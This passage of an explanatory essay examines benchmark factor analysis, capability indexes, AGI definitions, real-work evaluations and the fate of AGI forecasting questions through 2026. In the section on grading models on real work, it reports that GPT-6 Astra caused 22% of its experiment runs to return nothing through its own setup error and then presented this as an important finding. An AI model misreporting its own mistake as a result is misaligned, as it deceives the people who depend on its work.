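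They concluded that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that using it as a test of logical reasoning requires more evidence. Epoch AI also grades benchmarks for quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of the eight benchmarks it had recently considered, Epoch AI approved one, called three flawed and found too little information to judge the other four.

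### Extracting a general factor

Individual benchmarks have many faults, but not all the same ones, so combining many benchmarks might give a more reliable measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how researchers have tried this with factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on schoolchildren. The researchers start with a table of models and scores, like this invented one.

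| Model | Mathematics | History | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The next step is to calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Here mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both history and programming, and those two correlate at 0.7 with each other. The researcher then supposes that a single factor f lies behind all the scores:

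x_i = λ_i f + e_i

This is the model that Sühr and colleagues used for the items of one test, applied to whole tests. λ_i is again the loading and e_i the noise, and rescaling the scores so that every test has the same average and spread removes the baseline. If nothing but the factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. That is enough to find the loading for mathematics:

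λ² = (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.7 = 0.91, so λ = 0.96

The same calculation gives a loading of 0.84 for each of the other two tests. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 91% of the variation in mathematics and 70% in each of the others, an average of 77%.

Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because the loadings are chosen to reproduce the three correlations. A fourth test provides a check. If a biology exam correlates at 0.7 with mathematics, a single factor would give it a loading of 0.7 / 0.96, or 0.73, and a correlation of about 0.61 with history. If its correlation with history is actually 0.9, the two exams share something that mathematics doesn't, such as a need for memorised facts, and the researcher has to add a second factor.

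Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. It doesn't separate what the tests share from each test's own errors, so it tends to give higher figures. On the invented table, the first component accounts for 84% of the variation.

### What the studies found

Kearns summarises three studies that applied such methods to language models.

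| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Strongest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 34 tasks | 0.56 | 33% of the variation that the factors share |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | Tests from a public leaderboard | 0.73 | 65.6% of all variation |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 benchmarks | Not given | About 80% of all variation |

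In all three studies, AI models that did well on some tests tended to do well on others, as people do. The studies differ on how much of this pattern a single factor can explain. Burnell's team preferred three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their three-factor model fitted the data poorly, with a fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.90. A poor fit is unsurprising because the study had fewer AI models than tasks.

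Ilić and Gignac first assigned each test to one of the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, including reasoning, knowledge of mathematics, and reading and writing, but the resulting model did not fit. A model with a general factor (average loading 0.81) and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did fit. The first model's failure is some evidence that machine abilities don't divide up as human ones do, although nobody had designed the tests to separate those abilities.

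Ruan's team used three components, calculated from ordinary benchmarks, to predict how models would do on more complex tasks. Using only the results of weaker models, they predicted the results of stronger ones better than they could from the amount of computing used in training. This showed that a combined score can predict results on other tests, which often hasn't been shown for a single benchmark score.

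### What a strong factor could be

Kearns argues that larger language models do better on most tests, so a factor analysis that ignores size will find one dominant factor that largely reflects the number of parameters. Similarly, reading, arithmetic and running speed would be correlated in a group of children aged 5 to 15, largely because older children are better at all three.

Kearns, who also worked on Bean's review, therefore built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. It fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the approach Ruan's team used.

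The earlier studies support this explanation only in part. Burnell's strongest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the two shared about half their variation. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained 25% of the variation in their general factor. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. A better measure might explain more of the variation.

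The factor could be real even if size explained all of it. Size might improve a general capacity that helps with everything, or many separate abilities at once, and either would produce the same correlations. To tell them apart, researchers could improve a model at one kind of task and see whether it also gets better at unrelated ones, much as Cronbach and Meehl suggested coaching pupils.

Shared training data can also create a common factor in test scores. Public leaderboards include many versions of the same few models, and Ilić and Gignac cut a list of 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. If one family of models has learned from better textbooks or from leaked test questions, its scores will rise on many tests. The tests also often have similar requirements. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model that is bad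 at following instructions loses marks on all of these, whatever their subject.

A general factor also describes only how systems differ from one another. Pocket calculators' scores on addition, multiplication and square roots would probably be positively correlated if the calculators varied in quality, but no one would call the best calculator generally intelligent. A task that every model fails adds nothing to the factor, because the scores don't vary. The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, so including it in a factor analysis would have changed almost nothing.

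### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 136.6 on it, and o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.1. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first models that reason before answering came out, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't.

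The index shows this trend more reliably than it ranks the leading models. The 90% confidence interval for o3 is 3.2 points wide (145.3 to 148.5), and the top five models in October 2026 were within three points of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Scores can also change after a model's release. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164.

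Lee also calculated separate indexes for mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software was lower than Fable 5.1's 167. Somebody who used the overall index to choose a model for writing programs would have been misled, because GPT-6 Astra led that index by two points.

### Ten human abilities

A different approach is to decide in advance which abilities matter and score a machine on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches "a well-educated adult" in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow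 skills at the bottom.

They chose ten areas and gave each one 10% of the total, so that a score of 100% would mean AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
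| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, and a single general factor would not have shown this difference.

Critics have objected to the equal weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the underlying theory comes from research on people, but that the weights, the adapted tests and the rule for certifying AGI were chosen for this definition. The theory gives no reason why speed should count as much as reasoning. Changing the weights has a moderate effect. GPT-5 would score 52% if storing memories counted double, and 61% if mathematics did. The weights affect how close a system seems to be to AGI, but not whether it meets the definition, because a system with full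 marks in every area scores 100% whatever the weights are.

The choice of areas affects what a score means, even a score of 100%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten areas with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities. The list includes smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they were defining a digital intelligence. It also has a single entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories, although newer versions of the theory behind the list separate them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the two, GPT-5 would have scored 61% across nine areas.

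*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging at all, because a high score in one area can then make up for a complete lack of ability in another. It proposes a family of stricter averages:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_10 are the scores in the ten areas, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and p controls how heavily a weakness counts. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When p is 0.5, it gets 49%. As p approaches 0, its score falls to 0 because it scores 0 on memory storage. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24%.

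This corrects one fault and introduces another. The penalty seems fair in GPT-5's case, because a machine that can't store new memories couldn't do most jobs for long. But a deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero overall under the strictest versions of the formula. Chen and colleagues made a similar point about Stephen Hawking's physical limitations. Some weaknesses matter far more than others to general intelligence, but the formula treats all ten areas alike.

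Both scoring methods also assume that tests of a human ability measure the same ability in a machine. One reason to doubt this is that Ilić and Gignac failed to find the human abilities in leaderboard scores. Another is that it is hard to test people and machines under the same conditions. For instance, a person takes a memory test without notes, while a model may have software that stores text for it.

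### Grading models on real work

If an index measures general ability, models with higher scores should usually be better at work that isn't in any benchmark. Epoch AI has begun to check this with tasks from its own employees' jobs. The idea came from its article *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one of its researchers tried to get AI agents to do his job and they failed every task.

In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and each met 65% of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

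A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because, as Hong and colleagues note, the models may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of answers from the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. An employer would reject the whole report, even if most of it were sound. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 82%, it will do so in about 14%.

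In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's own tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

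The 17-point gap suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. Suppose there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap would then have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be about 10 points and the lead would be clear. In both cases, the result applies only to the work of one small research group. It doesn't refute the index, because two models can have the same average across many benchmarks and still differ at a particular kind of work.

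Even a model that could do 24% of such tasks would fail all 11 about one time in twenty. The choice of tasks also lowered the success rate, because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The result is good evidence that these models could not take over most of the group's work in November 2026, but weak evidence about how much of it they could do.

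The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, gives similarly low success rates. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the AI's work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the test first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports completion rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. One reader of Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 had completed only 1.7% of the projects, although it scored 57% on the ten human abilities.

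Tests of real work rank different models first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, even though the model was bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable, while Epoch AI used tasks its own staff do. Both rankings could be accurate for the work they cover.

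## What became of the forecasting questions, 2020 to December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI had settled famous mathematical problems, but the best-known forecasting question about "weakly general AI" was still open. Forecasters had tied such questions to particular tests, some of which were no longer run, so the answers depended on what happened to the tests as well as on what machines could do.

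### Questions whose test disappeared

For Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, 72 people forecast whether that year's contest would show significant progress. They put the chance at 33%. The contest never took place, and the question resolved as "ambiguous", so no forecast counts as right or wrong.

Anthony (2018), in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema*, asked about the next contest. Seventy-seven forecasters together expected a best score of 88.7%. That contest didn't take place either, and the question was resolved as ambiguous in December 2020. RoBERTa had meanwhile scored 90.1% on the published schemas. The forecasters had probably seen that result, since they could revise their numbers until May 2020, but they got no credit for being close because the question was about a contest.

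The question on the Loebner silver medal lasted an even shorter time. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest. Five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous after 33 days, presumably because the prize no longer existed.

Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was more popular and did not name the contest. It attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and waiting for a ruling. Evidence that arrived a few months later could have supported "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Jones and Bergen's judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the real person, which suggests "yes". But most of those judges were not experts, which makes "no" defensible, and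 silver medals were no longer being awarded, which makes "ambiguous" defensible.

### Three clauses that may have been met

Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass four tests: a Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus rules only on the question as a whole, so there is no official ruling on each test. The usual view is that only the game is left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted the other three as passed in February 2026, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

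His tally is too generous in two ways. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original schemas and 77.7% on WinoGrande, both below the 90% the clause requires. He also named three different systems, while the criteria require one system to do everything. A later model may well meet all three clauses alone. GPT-5 is a good candidate, since it passed Jones and Bergen's longer test and got full marks for mathematics when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it on ten human abilities.

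| Clause | Best evidence that a machine has met it | What might stop it from counting |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed in Jones and Bergen's experiments | Most judges had no special expertise |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | UNICORN scored 91.3% on WinoGrande in 2021, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.5% on a corrected set of the original schemas | UNICORN was a specialised system, and the original schemas may not be "robust" enough |
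| SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | GPT-4, in 2023 | The system has to work from images of the exam pages |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, all 24 rooms | Specialised game-playing programs | They practised for far more than 100 hours |

The Turing test clause is the hardest of these three to judge, because it refers to "the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" and nobody ever won one. Metaculus' administrators noticed that Loebner judges had asked the programs Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the clause meant "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". This reading makes the clause a better measure of conversation, and it probably excludes the San Diego experiment, in which most judges made small talk. The administrators adopted it after people had begun forecasting, so anyone who had assumed an easier test had been predicting a different event.

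A blog post of May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, uses records of the 2018 contest to work out what this type of test involved. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post's author expected this to be the last clause that a machine would meet, because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike an exam with fixed questions, a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Metaculus users at the time gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four clauses by July 2024. The author could not imagine how that would happen, and no system met them all by that date.

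The author also suspected that a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by bad luck. If four judges decide independently, the chance of fooling at least two is as follows:

| Chance of fooling each judge | Chance of fooling at least two of four |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% (a perfect imitation) | 69% |
| 59% (GPT-5 in San Diego) | 81% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5 in San Diego) | 94% |

The clause requires a system that can "reliably" pass, but a perfect imitation of a person would fail this contest almost a third of the time. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would fail less often, but only against judges like those in San Diego. Nobody has published a test of the leading models of late 2026 with informed judges and 25 minutes of questioning, so we don't know where they would fall in this table.

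### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game, the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid. To earn the first points, the player must climb down ladders, jump a gap and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key. Programs that learn by trying random moves and repeating whatever scores points make no progress, because random moves almost never reach the key, so the game became a famous test of whether a machine could explore sensibly.

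In 2018 researchers at Uber announced Go-Explore, which got through the game with a method that no human player could use. Whenever the program reached somewhere new, it saved the exact state of the game. It could later load that state and explore from there without playing its way back. The researchers then trained a neural network to follow the good routes it had found from the start. A later version learned to play its way back to promising places, but it still played for billions of frames, while the clause allows 100 hours, or about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. Go-Explore also could not hold a conversation or do mathematics, so it could not have counted as the "unified" system.

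Language models could already read about the game, but they could hardly see or control it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an informal test of Operator, OpenAI's 2025 web-browsing agent. Because Operator saw so poorly, the blogger had it play a simplified game with similar puzzles. It worked out which objects were dangerous and found a use for a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. Then it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up, and it finished only after the blogger told it to keep pressing the button. The blogger concluded that Operator met the clause "per its original intention". That is hard to accept, since the clause specifies visual input, which Operator failed at, and a person supplied the last step.

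The case was much stronger by autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal* in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. A year earlier, the median forecast for the game's sequel in Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) had been July 2029. On 21 September GPT-6 Astra also won *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026). Kenny, who has never won the game, had spent months building software to help models play it, but this time the model wrote all of its own.

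Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that a team of four agents defeated the game's final dragon in October after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Nobody gave the agents roles or a plan.

None of these runs satisfies the clause. They involve other games, and the *Minecraft* agents controlled their characters by writing programs, not by looking at the screen and pressing keys. GPT-6 Astra played *NetHack* through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code. The models have probably also read online guides to all three games. The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game is still its score on ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games have no guides, but those games wait for the player to move and never require a well-timed jump.

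### The moving median

The median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder, and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. It then began to move further into the future. The table gives three subsequent forecasts for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Time from forecast to median |
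|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | September 2025 | December 2026 | October 2029 | 22 months |
| September 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | May 2030 | 19 months |
| October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | 10 months |

The median slipped by nearly nine months in 21 months, so it is tempting to conclude that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. But the forecast date of anything that hasn't happened yet tends to move later, even if nobody learns anything else. Let F(t) be the chance, according to the original forecast, that the event happens by date t. If it has not happened by now, the new median m satisfies

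F(m) = (1 + F(now)) / 2

In January 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 10 September 2025. Once that date passed without a resolution, their median should have moved to the date by which they had originally given a 62.5% chance of resolution, if nothing else had changed their views. That date is about May 2028, assuming the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles. The actual median in September 2025 was April 2027, more than a year earlier. The same calculation from the September 2025 forecast puts the expected October 2026 median at about October 2029, and the actual median was two years earlier. Forecasters were therefore becoming more optimistic about reaching the threshold even though the median moved later.

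Part of this apparent optimism is probably due to neglect. The published forecast combines the forecasts of about 1,800 people, many of whom seldom update theirs. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus still showed a 25% chance that the date would be before 23 September, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected the administrators to decide later that an earlier announcement counted. Anyone who did not expect that should have ruled out the past dates, which would have moved the median from September 2027 to about November 2028. That is still almost a year earlier than automatic drift alone would have put it.

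The median forecast also drifted later on a smaller question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. In December 2024 the median was July 2025. It had moved to October 2025 by March and to January 2026 by May, though only three people had joined the original 58 forecasters. The median stayed seven or eight months away, as it would if forecasters thought the event equally likely in any month.

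In December 2024, the median forecaster on the 30-minute question expected a machine to master the game about a year and a half before weakly general AI, so forecasters presumably did not expect the game to be the clause that delayed weakly general AI. But by 2026, people commonly described the game as the only clause left.

### Why the question was still open

Under the question's title, somebody has to devise a system, test it and announce the result. The date of resolution is therefore

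R = min over systems [ max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) ] + d

where t₁ to t₄ are the dates on which a given system could first pass each of the four tests, and d is the delay before somebody runs the remaining tests, publishes the results and gets a ruling. The system that completes the set earliest determines the date, and for that system only the last clause matters. Suppose that a model could pass three of the tests in 2025 and the fourth in March 2026, and that the delay is 14 months. The question resolves in May 2027. If the model could have passed the first three tests in 2020, it would still resolve in May 2027.

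Requiring all four clauses also makes the date later than forecasts for each clause alone suggest. If the four dates were independent, a forecaster would need to be about 84% confident that each clause would be met by a given date to give even odds that all four would be, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. The effect is smaller than this because better models do better at most things, so the dates are related.

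If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody runs the missing test properly and publishes the result, the median wait is 14 months. By comparison, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in six months.

Three explanations are commonly given for why the question is still open: machines still can't meet one of its clauses, nobody has run the tests, or forecast dates drift while a question is unresolved. Drift explains only why the date moved, so the reason must be one of the other two. For the game, I think inability was the main reason until about 2025, when agents like Operator could barely recognise a ladder. By autumn 2026 it was probably lack of interest. The clause allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, so a tester could presumably pause the game while a slow model runs, but a developer gains more attention from *Minecraft* than from a game that specialised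 programs beat in 2018. However, 100 hours of play would cost about $2,400 at the hourly rate of the *Portal* run. One determined forecaster could have paid for that, which counts slightly against lack of interest as the explanation.

 

The Turing test clause is less clear. The administrators read it as requiring informed judges. Nobody has run such a test, and a judge who has practised on language models might still be able to tell any of them from a human.

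### Errors in both directions

A fixed threshold can give the wrong date for when AI gained an ability. The official date is too early if a system met the threshold without having the ability, and too late if a system had the ability before anyone showed that it met the threshold.

The four clauses have made AI systems look both more and less capable than they were. UNICORN scored above 90% on WinoGrande when models still failed easy questions about stories. Go-Explore reached the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* without learning the game as a person would. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical person while the game clause remained unmet.

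For the question as a whole, the second error has become more likely. The Jacobian counterexample had appeared by July 2026. In September, as AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal OpenAI model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Someone who thinks of "weakly general" as a modest description would find it odd to withhold it from such systems because of an Atari game. AGI Society fairly cautions that abilities spread over several systems don't all belong to GPT-6 Astra, which is also why the "unified" requirement exists.

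Some forecasters argue that adversarial Turing tests are bound to produce late dates, because a model's abilities are uneven and an expert judge will look for the weakest. By the time a machine reaches human level in its weakest ability, they say, it will be far above human level at most other things. In October 2025, Metaculus' median date for a machine passing the long, informed, adversarial test was May 2029. If these forecasters are right, that date is a better guide to when a model's weakest skills will reach human level than to when its strongest ones will matter.

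Late dates also distort the questions that build on them. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Counted from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 median for the more demanding question on "general AI". Different people answered the three questions, and medians can't strictly be added, but the order makes some sense because "general AI" has to be able to assemble a model car, which superintelligence may not have to do.

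The two errors can also offset each other. If one clause is too easy and another is delayed, the question might resolve near the date when most people would say general AI arrived. A forecaster could then earn a good score on a question that measured nothing well.

Forecasters have also made large errors on clearly worded questions about AI, so unclear wording does not explain all of their errors. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Problems.

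### Asking less

The simplest way to avoid a faulty threshold is to forecast a result without treating it as a sign of anything else. On Metaculus, 755 forecasters expected the highest score by any system on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 to be 96.5%. They didn't have to decide whether the test measures intelligence, and the answer will be clear. Another question, whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, resolved "no" without any dispute about what AGI means. Such questions are easy to settle, but readers have to work out for themselves what the answers imply about general intelligence.

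### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, the psychologist who later disputed Chen and colleagues' claim in *Nature*, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They tried to set terms that would still test the larger claim of general intelligence but be harder to meet by a trick. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both agreed that this would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

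The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

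The design corrects several faults of the Metaculus questions. A task counts as done if it is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. That removes much of the delay d. Because two failures are allowed, one badly chosen task can't delay the result. A system with an independent 90% chance at each task has only a 35% chance of doing all ten, but a 93% chance of doing at least eight.

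The judges have to decide how much tailoring to a task is acceptable, how general the systems are, and what would have been feasible if somebody had tried. Readers of the bet also pointed out that it doesn't specify how often a system has to succeed, so a company could pick its one good legal brief out of hundreds. Writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code can be easy or very hard, depending on the program.

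The list also sets a very high standard. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and of experts would complete six tasks and still need two of those four to pass. One reader objected that hardly anybody can write a Pulitzer-calibre book. A failure in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI lacks general intelligence.

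On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The same day, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, which bear directly on the video game task. The Navier–Stokes proof followed within days. The judges decide whether either result is enough.

### Indexes

Metaculus has experimented with combining many questions into an index. The person creating an index chooses questions that together bear on a vague concept, gives each a weight, and marks whether a "yes" should raise or lower the total. Metaculus then combines the forecasts into one number between −100 and 100. For an index of how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, workshop participants each distributed ten points among the proposed questions, and this process produced eight questions.

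One bad question has a limited effect on an index. If eight questions have equal weight and one resolves the wrong way, the total moves by at most 25 points on a 200-point scale, whereas a single unmet clause decides the whole "weakly general AI" question. But an index can't date an event or settle a bet on it, because no particular value means that the event has happened. The weights are also a matter of opinion. Metaculus admits they can be "completely vibes-based" and hopes people will argue about them. Its first index doesn't measure the arrival of AGI, because the workshop told participants to assume that AGI arrives in 2030.

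### Defining AI by the work it replaces

Other forecasters have given up tests and instead define milestones by what an employer would do. The AI Futures Project uses several such milestones.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Mid-2028 (one forecaster's median, April 2026) |
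| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts' median, if it happens by 2100) |

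These milestones don't include a test that a developer could train a model to pass. Their definitions are also close to what people care about, so there is little left to infer once AI reaches one. But it is hard to tell whether AI has reached one. No company is likely to have to choose between dismissing its engineers and giving up AI, so somebody has to estimate which it would prefer.

Forecasters therefore still need measurements, and have to decide how these relate to the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been using METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call it a weakness that nobody knows which length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster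 lowered his estimate of that length from three years to one. Keeping the milestone separate from the measurement had the advantage that he could revise his opinion of the evidence without changing the milestone. On Metaculus, a similar change would have altered the question.

Much of the evidence is also inside the companies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to 2027 mainly because of one METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Such a large revision may be justified, but few outsiders can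 check it.

In the survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI exists when more than half of a panel's members agree that a commercially available system meets the definition. The definition compares the system with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people start to work with AI. The word "every" makes the definition strict, since a system that falls short in one occupation doesn't meet it, just as one Atari game can delay resolution of the Metaculus question.

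The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier, even though its definition is harder to meet, since it requires beating top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The gap therefore mostly reflects different beliefs about AI, and perhaps about how quickly a panel would agree. The experts also answered in April and May, before the year's largest surprises.

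A panel can consider developments that nobody foresaw when writing the question, but its members are then forecasting one another's opinions, as the bettors on Manifold's "weak AGI" market were. Such forecasts are easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error about this kind of question in the report on an earlier survey.
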